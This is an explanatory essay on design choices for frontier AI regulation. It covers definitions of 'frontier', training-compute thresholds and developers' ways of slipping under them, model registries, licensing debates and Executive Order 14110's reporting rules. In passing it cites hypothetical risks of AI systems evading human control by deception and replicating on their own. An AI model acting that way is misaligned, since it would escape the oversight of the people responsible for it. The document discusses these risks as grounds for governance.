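# Helen Toner and Tim Fist on Design Choices for Frontier AI Regulation

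## The 2023 workshops and which models a law should cover

In October 2023, Helen Toner and Tim Fist published *Regulating the AI Frontier: Design Choices and Constraints*, a short policy post on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose AI models of a given time. Toner was then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Fist was a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. They considered which models a law on frontier AI should cover and what the developers of those models should have to do. They advised the US government to start by requiring information about the leading models, and to leave licenses and fixed safety rules for later.

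Companies had released a run of powerful models in the months before. Well-known researchers, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had warned that systems not far beyond these could help people carry out cyber, chemical or biological attacks, or could even replicate on their own and cause harm. Experts disagreed about whether and when such dangers would arrive. Google, Microsoft, lawmakers and civil society groups had proposed plans for regulation, but Toner and Fist thought none was ready to become law.

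CSET and CNAS held workshops over the summer of 2023 to work on the missing details. Participants came from academia, civil society and industry, and included both supporters and skeptics of frontier AI regulation. Staff from Microsoft and OpenAI served as technical contributors. The post gives Toner and Fist's own takeaways, which do not necessarily represent the other participants' views. It includes no votes or counts, so readers cannot tell how many participants agreed with a given conclusion.

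Toner sat, unpaid, on the nonprofit board of OpenAI, a company that any such law would cover. The post disclosed this and warned that powerful incumbents might capture the regulator. Fist was a listed author of the main existing proposal for frontier regulation, the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). It defined frontier models by the danger they could pose, a definition the post sets aside. This is not necessarily a reversal for Fist, because the white paper has 24 authors, states that being listed does not imply agreement with every claim, and records that some of the 24, whom it does not name, preferred the other definition. Toner appears in its acknowledgments.

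### Two meanings of "frontier"

Toner and Fist distinguished two possible meanings of "frontier AI." A moving-frontier definition covers models at or beyond the current limit of capability, so the models it covers change as the field advances. A risk-based definition covers every model above a set level of danger, however old it is.

A "thin" moving frontier includes only models with unprecedented capabilities or scale, while a "thicker" one also includes some models slightly behind. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, uses a thicker version in its database *Data on AI Models*. Epoch labels a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. The threshold rises as developers release larger models, so nobody has to revise the rule.

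Anderljung and colleagues chose a risk-based definition. They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include enabling a non-expert to design and make a new biological weapon, and evading human control by deception. The word "could" is important because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows what a model can do. This definition has the advantage of tying the law to the risks that justify it. Its weakness is that someone must assess how dangerous a model might be to determine whether the law applies, and Anderljung and colleagues conceded in the white paper that no rigorous method existed for doing this before training. A moving-frontier definition requires only a comparison with existing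 models.

In 2023, the choice between a moving-frontier rule and a risk-based rule made little practical difference. Anderljung and colleagues did not think any existing model posed a severe danger, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might, and suggested looking for it among the largest training runs. A moving-frontier rule would have covered the same models. The choice matters later, because once a record-setting model has become ordinary, only a risk-based rule still covers it.

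Neither definition deals well with narrow models. Toner and Fist noted that an advanced version of a tool like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, could pose serious risks while having almost nothing in common with a general-purpose chatbot. The white paper deliberately left out narrow models, even dangerous ones, and argued that more targeted laws suit them better. It cited researchers who had set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules and got more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Toner and Fist wrote that governments would probably need to manage all of these risks, though perhaps not within a single regulatory structure.

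They preferred the moving frontier because nobody could say where increasingly advanced general-purpose models were heading, and because they wanted the law to improve the government's visibility, meaning its knowledge of which advanced models exist, what they can do and how developers manage their risks. The reasoning holds for a law with that aim, since a regulator has little left to learn from old models. But dropping old models is a flaw in a law meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands, because a three-year-old model that can help someone build a weapon is no safer once newer models have overtaken it. The choice of definition therefore depends heavily on their other recommendation, that information should come first.

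Later usage partly matches theirs. The voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit use a moving-frontier definition, describing frontier AI as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. But the term still has no settled meaning. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several rival definitions, including the view that the term is simply hype.

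### Training compute as the dividing line

Whichever definition a legislature picks, companies need a test they can apply. The usual proposal is to measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often given in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

The quantity is a total number of operations, like the distance a car has traveled rather than its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. The white paper suggested 10^26 operations as a possible threshold, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 adopted the same number. Reaching it would take roughly 10,000 of these chips running at full speed for a year.

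Toner and Fist saw four advantages in such a line:

- For a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with capability, so new capabilities will probably appear first in the models that use the most of it.
- Compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify.
- The most compute-intensive models of 2023 cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high line exempts small developers automatically.
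- Compute comes from physical chips in data centers, which makes it possible to align the rules for AI developers with rules for the companies that run the hardware.

Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when precautions such as protecting the model from theft are still useful. They estimate that a 10^26 run would cost about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about chip rental prices, compared with $7 million for a 10^25 run.

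Toner and Fist nevertheless thought a compute threshold was unlikely to be a complete solution over the longer term, because new methods might use compute differently or need less of it. They also expected that strict duties would lead developers to adjust how they counted compute to stay below the threshold. They compared this to American banking, where institutions must report transactions above $10,000 and many people and businesses respond by splitting large sums into smaller ones.

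A hypothetical case shows how this could happen with AI. A common rule of thumb for language models puts training compute at 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token, plus about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text:

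6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

That is above a threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose the developer stops after 20 trillion tokens, saves the model, and records the remaining 20 trillion as the training of a second model that starts from the first. The finished model is identical, but each stage takes 6 × 10^25 operations, so both are under the threshold if the law counts them separately.

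The European Union's AI Act closes this gap by adding the stages together and counting cumulative compute, but a legislature still has to decide what goes into the total. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, the long main run on general data, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% and downstream developers repeat it constantly. That was reasonable in 2024 but soon became outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report industry estimates that training after the main run had grown to between 10% and 20% of the total. At 15%, a model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pretraining has a total of about 1.06 × 10^26, so a law with a threshold of 10^26 would cover it only if the later training counted.

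### Extra criteria, and where to start

The workshops therefore discussed other criteria for deciding which models to regulate. One was performance on benchmarks, which could test either broad ability or specific dangerous capabilities. Another was the amount of money or energy a model required, instead of the number of operations. The last was how far a model had become integrated into society, similar to the EU's special rules for very large online platforms, which apply from 45 million monthly users. Toner and Fist thought none of these criteria was perfect but suggested combining them with compute in some way.

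The criteria become usable at different times. A developer can't know a model's benchmark scores before training it, or its number of users before releasing it. Heim and Koessler rule out both criteria as a first test for that reason, and add that a developer might be able to adjust a benchmark score without making the model much less capable. Both criteria are better suited to covering models that a compute threshold has missed.

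A law could start with a narrow definition, such as a very high compute threshold, and use the extra criteria to bring in more models. Or it could start with a broad definition and let companies earn exemptions. Toner and Fist's example of the broad approach is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which exposes a wide range of online companies to liability but gives them safe harbor if they behave responsibly, for instance by taking down infringing material on notice. They did not choose between the two approaches. When a case is unclear, the narrow approach requires the regulator to notice the model and bring it in, while the broad one requires the company to show that it deserves an exemption. Small companies, unlike large ones, often cannot afford the paperwork, which is presumably why Anderljung and colleagues wanted a clear blanket exemption for models below a compute threshold such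 as 10^26 operations.

### How a fixed line ages

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model had passed 10^26 operations at the end of December 2024. The first was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates it at 4.6 × 10^26. By mid-2025, Epoch listed 33 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25. Of the 25 with numerical estimates, only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26. The other eight have no estimate, so the true number above 10^26 may have been higher.

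Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. It projects more than 200 by the start of 2030. Most of those would be well behind the frontier, since in the median scenario only about 11 new models in 2030 use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run.

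So if nobody changes it, a threshold that covered only one record-setting model in February 2025 becomes a risk-based definition in practice, because it covers every model above a fixed level, however old. Yet nobody has established that this level is dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no finding in the machine learning literature ties 10^26 operations to catastrophic potential. Supporters of the number mostly meant it as a rough way to catch the next generation of models.

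Toner and Fist saw part of this problem and said that the regulator must have authority to update the criteria regularly, but they did not say in which direction. Under a moving-frontier definition, the compute threshold has to rise as the largest training runs grow. Under a risk-based definition, it may have to fall, because better algorithms extract more capability from the same compute. The white paper suggested a threshold that decays by formula, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. Heim and Koessler list reasons for moving the threshold either way. The power to update it gives a regulator little guidance unless the statute also states which definition the threshold is meant to capture.

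### Critics and defenders of thresholds

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher also listed as an author of the 2023 white paper, became the best-known critic of compute thresholds. In a passage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes, she called the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She considered fixed thresholds shortsighted and expected them to do little to reduce the dangers they target. Heim and Koessler accept much of her premise. They argue that compute correlates with a model's prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but that each correlation is imperfect, so compute is a very crude proxy for risk. They therefore want to use the threshold only as an initial filter to identify models for regulators to examine. Evaluations would then determine which safeguards each model needs. Toner and Fist had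 taken a similar position the year before. Hooker's objection is much weaker against such a filter than against a rule that sets safety measures by compute alone.

A filter still fails if dangerous models fall below its threshold, and two papers from early 2025 explain how that could happen. Pistillo and Villalobos describe ways to gain capability without a matching rise in counted training compute, including fine-tuning, reusing an existing model to train a new one, and expanding a smaller model. The most troublesome is inference, the computing a model does each time someone uses it. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is efficient can usually replace about 99% of the training compute. On that estimate, a rival to the hypothetical model above could be trained with around 1.2 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold. It would need the extra computing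 for every answer, which makes the loophole expensive at scale but does not close it.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues more broadly that if scale stopped driving progress, laws based on scale would become less effective just as the risks grew. Leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, good training text was growing scarce, and new "reasoning" models improved by working longer on each question. But Grok-3, which appeared a month after Caputo's draft, used several times more training compute than any earlier model on Epoch's list, so developers had not given up on scale and were adding reasoning to it. Thresholds have therefore weakened less than Caputo feared. High training compute is still a good sign that a model is powerful, though low compute has become weaker evidence that it is not. Ansari (2026),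 in *Beyond Training*, similarly calls thresholds a useful pre-screen that needs separate rules for inference alongside it.

Defenders reply that the alternatives are worse. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in the weeks after California's governor vetoed a bill with a compute threshold in September 2024, argues that without a filter, developers would have to run expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model, which would put many startups out of business. To cover reasoning models, a law could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or add any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. The article admits that this last clause is a fudge, and the clause also brings back the problem of judging capability, which the compute threshold was meant to avoid. Pistillo and his coauthors defend thresholds as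 a trigger for further scrutiny in the law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, provided that the law includes a way to update them. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose draft Toner reviewed, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and wanted lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the number.

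### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July 2025, proposed basing a law's coverage on companies rather than models. The law could apply, for example, to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year or plans to in the current one, though the figure is only an illustration.

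Their main example is OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from September 2024. Its small version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. They also list questions that lawmakers would have to settle when writing a compute rule: whether to count compute spent on generating artificial training data, how to count a run that crashes and restarts, and, if a covered model produces a more efficient design, whether to cover a model that uses that design and takes less compute. Some risks don't come from a particular model, such as a spy stealing a valuable algorithm or an employee sabotaging safety systems. A company-based law could cover those risks, and it would not have to define a "new" model, because the company would report on its work at regular intervals.

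They consider two objections. The first is that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries, which is the $10,000 problem again. They answer that corporate, labor and banking law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that with perhaps five to ten American companies at the frontier, such tricks would be easy to spot. The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities might spread to many smaller developers. They concede that regulating the largest companies would not be enough in that case, though they think it would still be necessary. A moving-frontier definition would also miss those smaller developers.

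The proposal shares some of the problems of compute thresholds. A company that finds a much cheaper method can stay under a spending threshold as easily as under a compute threshold. A dollar figure also becomes outdated, since Epoch finds that investment in the largest training run has roughly tripled each year. The stronger part of the argument is that the list of companies changes slowly, and a regulator can keep track of ten firms more easily than two hundred models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also allow for hybrids, such as a law that covers everything risky a company does once it has trained a single model above 10^26 operations. Such a law would keep the compute threshold but rely on it much less.

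How precise any of these triggers needs to be depends on what happens to a company that meets it. Heim and Koessler suggest that crude measures should trigger only light, provisional duties, while better measures can justify more burdensome ones. A trigger for a reporting duty can catch some harmless models, since the mistake only means some paperwork for the developer. If the same trigger imposed a license requirement, it could delay a harmless model's release.

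## What to require first: registration and reporting before licensing

Toner and Fist ranked possible requirements by how soon a government could introduce them. They thought it could start collecting information from the developers of leading models almost at once. Stricter ideas from the workshops would have to wait: rules requiring specific security practices, rules on how developers test for dangerous capabilities, rules on the safeguards a risky model needs before release, and licensing, under which developers would need government permission to train a frontier model.

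Toner and Fist gave three reasons for delaying licensing. First, nobody had mature methods for managing the risks of frontier models, so there was little for a law to require. Second, government agencies lacked staff who understood AI, especially frontier AI. Third, a heavy regulatory burden would lead developers to build systems the law didn't cover.

The government did lack AI expertise. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a 2023 Stanford policy brief by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, reported that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government. Federal agencies had struggled even to list their own uses of AI. One list left out a facial recognition system that Customs and Border Protection used heavily, according to the group's law review article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024).

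The argument for postponing licenses, rather than never requiring them, rests on immature methods and a lack of agency staff, because both can improve with time. Waiting ten years would not remove the incentive to evade a heavy rule.

### The registry

Developers would report through a registry, an idea Toner and Fist took from *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a 2023 Carnegie Endowment commentary by Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly. The commentary starts with an analogy to corporations, which must register so that anyone dealing with them can be confident they are not a sham. Companies that handle nuclear materials and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens also register.

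In the Carnegie version, the government sets a threshold near or slightly above the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers of models above that threshold file a confidential description of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but they keep the model itself and the data files. Deploying or using an unregistered model becomes illegal, for customers as well as developers. A bank that wanted to use a new model would therefore ask for proof of registration, and a developer without it would lose the sale.

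Toner and Fist kept the analogy and suggested making registration a condition of legally using, buying or selling a model. They wanted the registry to cover planned models as well as finished ones, which could tell the government about a training run before it began. A developer could have to report:

- the training compute the model requires
- key facts about its training data and architecture, such as the number of parameters
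- its performance, including benchmark scores and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities
- the developer's risk management and security practices

The regulator would receive all this securely and decide what, if anything, to publish. Toner and Fist thought publication could help hold developers to account, but it could also give away valuable designs or help attackers find weaknesses in a company's security. The test results are probably the most useful item on the list. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* points out that researchers don't yet understand how training data and architecture shape a model's behavior. Meta trained a model on a carefully selected collection of scientific papers, and it still produced false science.

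A registry like this comes close to licensing, but a developer registers by filing information, whereas it gets a license only if an official approves. The Carnegie proposal blurs this distinction because its minimum penalty for an inadequate or deceptive filing is removal from the register. Nobody may use an unregistered model, so removal amounts to a ban. But the penalty is for bad reporting rather than danger, so a developer that reports honestly on a dangerous model stays registered.

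### The "seed crystal" and enforcement

Toner and Fist hoped the office running the registry would act as a "seed crystal" for government expertise. Its staff would learn about frontier models by handling the filings, so the government would have knowledgeable people if it later needed stricter rules. Hadfield and colleagues likewise expected a "nucleus" of public expertise.

Government offices do not always grow this way. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. Both parties have often supported the controls, yet the bureau lacks the money to enforce them properly and relies on outdated computer systems. Food labeling is a closer parallel because it also depends on what companies report. The Food and Drug Administration stopped randomly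 checking labels, and in 1994 congressional auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a more encouraging case. Bullock (2026) says it has had early successes and has ten times the funding of its American counterpart. But its staff test models themselves, and they probably learn more that way than they would from reading companies' filings.

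Toner and Fist say very little about enforcement. They proposed no penalties for failing to register, and left open whether the registry should be a new agency or an office in an existing department. Hadfield and colleagues had suggested placing a registry in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2024) later proposed a more detailed design. It would fine developers a percentage of annual turnover, make business users check that a model is registered, and have developers confirm or update their entries twice a year. The registry would include no licensing requirements or mandatory standards.

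Enforcing registration through customers is cheap for the government, but it doesn't work when a company trains a model only for its own use. No buyer will ask for proof of registration, so the government would have to find the model and rely on fines.

### The duties left for later

Toner and Fist thought that rules to prevent model theft were the closest to ready. A trained model is a set of files that someone could copy, so existing security standards largely apply. Their examples included ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and CMMC, the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification program. Progress has been slow even on these rules. In *Radical Optionality* (April 2026), Winter and Bullock were still asking the federal government for comprehensive voluntary standards, and suggested making compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts.

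Mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities were further off, because experts had not agreed on which tests to run. Toner and Fist proposed that developers first report whatever tests they were already running, and that the government turn these into requirements over time. They saw an early form of this in "responsible scaling policies," in which companies commit to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. To stop developers "grading their own homework," the government would need to support independent auditors and have its own testing expertise, especially in areas it knows well, such as nuclear technology.

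Toner and Fist listed mandatory external audits, whistleblower protections and industry-wide sharing of incident reports only as ideas worth investigating further. That caution makes sense for audits, since Guha and colleagues warn that auditors paid by companies may approve them without real scrutiny. It is harder to explain for whistleblower protections, because protecting an employee from dismissal requires no agreed tests and few technical staff. Winter and Bullock consider it one of the least burdensome ways to get information. They want the protection to cover dangers that break no law, which matters more in AI because there are few AI laws. American railroad workers who report hazardous conditions already have such protection.

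Guha and colleagues also disagreed about incidents. Their first recommendation was that developers report harmful AI behavior to the government, supplemented by light registration. A reporting system needs few staff, and the FDA's system for medicines had already helped identify threats.

### Computing providers

A registry depends on developers coming forward, so the government also needs a way to notice those who don't. A small number of companies run the large data centers where frontier models are trained. Toner and Fist suggested a know-your-customer rule, which would require these companies to verify the identities of their very large customers. Those customers would also have to state how they planned to use the computing power, and the law would require security practices that large data centers typically follow already.

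Toner and Fist kept these duties light because burdensome rules on large clusters of the best chips might push developers to spread training across many sites or use less advanced chips. Regulators would find that much harder to track. Toner and Fist acknowledged that nobody knew how feasible such workarounds were.

Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, described a much more demanding system in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024). Microsoft, for example, could need a license for its data centers, and OpenAI could need one license to train a model there and another to release it. Smith wanted rules at each stage because someone could steal a model during training, before any rule on its release applied.

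In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) doubts that outsiders can detect training, since a rented cluster training a model looks the same as one forecasting the weather. This is a serious problem for an international treaty but a smaller one for a know-your-customer rule, which relies on the provider's own records. A provider is unlikely to overlook a customer who spends tens of millions of dollars on one training run.

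### The dispute over licensing

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted licensing from the start. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces the plan they released in September 2023, a month before the post. The plan would cover companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. They would register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, they would need programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but a year later the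 framework was still only a proposal.

Blumenthal and Hawley would thus have made licenses depend on practices that Toner and Fist considered too immature to require. CSET, where Toner worked, raised a similar problem in its response to the framework, saying that the government needed to define what it meant by safety, responsibility and harm before licensing companies. CSET was open to licensing in principle, and its executive director had told a House committee that June that the country might need a new body to license AI software.

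Large AI companies were among those that supported licensing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared a license for a frontier model to a driver's license at a hearing on September 12, 2023, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also asked Congress for a licensing agency. Guha and colleagues point out that companies calling for licenses may benefit because licenses can keep out competitors. Microsoft and OpenAI had supplied the technical contributors to the workshops, yet Toner and Fist advised delaying licensing, which both companies' leaders had requested.

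Jess Whittlestone, a contributor to the 2023 white paper, favored much the same order as Toner and Fist. In the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch*, she called for visibility first, then better evaluations, then enforceable standards. But she already believed that frontier AI would probably need some form of licensing. She worried that licensing would entrench the leading companies, and wanted to combine it with competition rules and legal liability, so that a licensed developer would still have to pay for some of the harm its models caused.

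Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the September hearing that transparency and audits were necessary but only "half measures." He argued that understanding a harmful system does not stop the harm, and that companies turn procedural duties into box-checking. Such measures give lawmakers "the illusion that we've done enough," he said, according to Conventus Law's summary of his testimony. He wanted rules on how companies design AI systems, and bans on practices such as predictive policing. Much of his testimony concerned surveillance and discrimination, problems that Toner and Fist had said frontier regulation would not solve. But his warning also applies to a registry, because Congress could set one up and consider the job done.

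### Objections to a central regulator

Other critics feared that a central regulator would have too much power. Ball expects lobbying from AI companies and from groups whose work AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry. These groups might, for example, press for a rule that a licensed professional must review an AI system's output. Lobbyists would gain little from influencing a simple registry, because it has no approval to withhold. But the objection would apply if the registry grew into a powerful regulator, as Toner and Fist hoped it might.

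Winter and Bullock describe this as the fear of giving the government a hammer. They reply that gathering information and hiring experts do not lend themselves to abuse, and that elected officials should supervise the agencies. Bullock admits he can't promise that nobody will misuse the new authority.

Some critics would rather regulate how people use AI. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the hearing that existing laws covered many uses and that high-risk sectors could have stricter licensing where necessary. Koonin thinks governments can regulate uses but cannot control development, because a company that found the rules intolerable could move abroad or release its models openly. Ball opposes a central regulator but thinks rules on uses are not enough. With only those rules, if criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each case,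 and the developer would have had little duty to prevent them.

Despite his doubts, Koonin ends up with a position close to Toner and Fist's. He would have companies keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, which a government body could examine in confidence, rather than require them to get approval before release. He also sees merit in letting that body require fixes, a power Toner and Fist did not propose for the registry.

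### From information to action

If a developer reported that its new model could help design a biological weapon, the registry office would know about the danger, but nothing in Toner and Fist's proposal would let it stop the release. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* argues that disclosure works best when the people who receive the information can check it and act on it. Toner and Fist give the office no explicit power to do either. Other officials might be able to act under existing laws, and Hadfield and colleagues expected a registry to help officials enforce export controls and restrictions on biological weapons.

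Toner and Fist did not discuss such a case. They wrote that better information would help the government assess risks and, "if warranted," introduce a fuller set of rules later. So they would probably answer that a registry prepares the government to act, but the power to act must come from a later decision. They did not say what evidence would justify that decision or who would make it.

If the stricter rules needed a new statute, Congress would have to legislate twice, which would be difficult. By Winter and Bullock's count, it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Winter and Bullock suggest conditional rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, the law that created the registry could also forbid a developer to release any model that failed a test for weapons capabilities until the regulator had reviewed it. But someone would have to choose the test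 in advance, and the lack of agreed tests was one of Toner and Fist's main reasons for waiting.

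## Executive orders: from compulsory reports to voluntary review, 2023 to 2026

Toner and Fist published their post on October 26, 2023. Four days later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report to the government. An order of that size takes months to draft, so the published post almost certainly did not shape it. Both probably drew on ideas already in circulation, such as the white paper's suggested threshold of 10^26 operations.

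### What Executive Order 14110 required

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Biden used an old one. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make sure that American industry can supply the national defense, and collect information from companies for that purpose. The order, whose text is in the Federal Register (2023), gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. The reports had to cover:

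- training that was under way or planned, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the holder guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and flaws, and what the company had done in response

Until official guidance on red-team testing existed, companies had to report any tests they had run for four dangers: making biological weapons easier to obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Toner and Fist had recommended a similar starting point, with developers reporting the tests they already ran.

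The order defined a dual-use foundation model by the dangers it could pose, as the white paper had. Nobody could apply that definition reliably, so the order used a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute until Commerce set its own technical conditions. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls this the first real-world example of a compute threshold. Commerce had to update the conditions regularly, but the order did not specify whether to raise or lower the threshold.

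Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, had a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower than the general one. This only partly addressed the problem of narrow models, which Toner and Fist had left open. The drug-discovery system in the white paper's example searched for toxic chemicals, so a larger version would not clearly count as biological.

The order also covered hardware. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and total power. That is about 320,000 of the A100 chips described earlier. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the model threshold in

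10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

In practice it would take longer, since chips rarely run at their theoretical maximum. The cluster reports gave the government a second but incomplete way to notice a large training run, because a cluster half that size, which nobody had to report, could do the same training in about 23 days.

The order told Commerce to propose rules for cloud companies under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. A provider would have to report any foreign customer who rented its machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would have to verify their customers' identities and keep records such as names, payment sources and internet addresses. Toner and Fist had suggested a know-your-customer rule for all very large users of compute. The order's version would not have revealed an American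 company that rented a cluster and didn't report it.

The order went further than their registry in one respect. The registry relied on customers to refuse unregistered models, whereas the order's reporting duty began with training and so covered even a model that a company built only for its own use.

### The proposed reporting rule

On January 26, 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. On September 11 it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Under the rule, a company would email the bureau each quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, had acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would reply with detailed questions on the topics in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to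 report would have to confirm that for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected them to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If there were 15, that would be about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The bureau's estimates may be low, but even several times that much work would be trivial for a company that spends $70 million on a training run. This evidence suggests that Toner and Fist were right that reporting was feasible.

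The estimate could be as low as zero because the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use." The bureau also wrote that future updates might limit how many more companies the rule covered, which implies that the threshold would rise. Although the order defined its models by danger, the bureau seems to have thought of them more as models at a moving frontier.

The draft dealt with some of the counting tricks that Toner and Fist had worried about. It counted fine-tuning as training, and it dropped the order's condition that a cluster be in a single data center. But it applied to any "training run" above 10^26 operations and did not specify when to add consecutive runs together, so a developer might still have split one run into two to stay below the threshold.

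The Defense Production Act allows the government to issue subpoenas, inspect records and take sworn testimony, powers that Toner and Fist had not discussed. But because it is a defense law, the bureau had to justify every question by the needs of the defense industry. It argued, for example, that weapons makers would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure. The act also forbids publishing what companies submit unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. That left little room for Toner and Fist's idea that the regulator could choose to publish some of the information.

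The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, and the policy database AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). President Trump rescinded the underlying order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so the proposal no longer had an order to carry out. Grok-3, the first model known to have passed 10^26 operations, came out the following month.

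### Toner's 2024 testimony

Six days after the bureau published its proposal, Toner testified before the Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley, whose framework would have required licenses. She had left OpenAI's board the previous November, after the board fired Sam Altman and he returned. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), which gave only her own views, she cited the bureau's proposal and asked Congress to put the new reporting requirements into statute. A statute would have remained in force after the presidency changed four months later.

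Much of Toner's testimony follows the 2023 post. She said that the science of measuring and managing AI risks is immature, and she prioritized information so that the government could respond as the technology changes. She commended the senators' work on their framework but still did not ask for developers to be licensed.

But in the testimony, Toner wanted Congress to act immediately on several ideas that the post had left for later. Toner asked Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections, and suggested requiring audits for some AI systems and creating a federal authority to license the auditors. Otherwise, Toner argued, lawmakers have to take a company's word for what it is doing. An auditor can examine confidential material that the company would never publish. Toner also asked Congress to clarify who is liable when AI causes harm, and to require companies to provide information about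 models they use internally.

In 2023 the immature science of AI safety was a reason to delay strict rules, but by 2024 companies were using it as an argument against regulation in general. Toner replied that they kept building more capable systems anyway, "science or no science." The two positions are compatible, since reporting and audits don't require a settled science of safety. Toner attributed her new urgency partly to serving on OpenAI's board, which had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line."

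The post had left open how a government would move from gathering information to imposing stricter rules. In the testimony, Toner also offered a partial answer, pointing to "if-then commitments," the idea behind companies' voluntary responsible scaling policies. She called them a helpful framework for government oversight but did not propose specific triggers.

The post presented a registry as a potential "seed crystal" for government expertise. The testimony called for faster federal hiring and enough money for technical agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This is a more direct way to build expertise, and probably a more reliable one, because the Bureau of Industry and Security was so poorly funded.

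### The federal testing body

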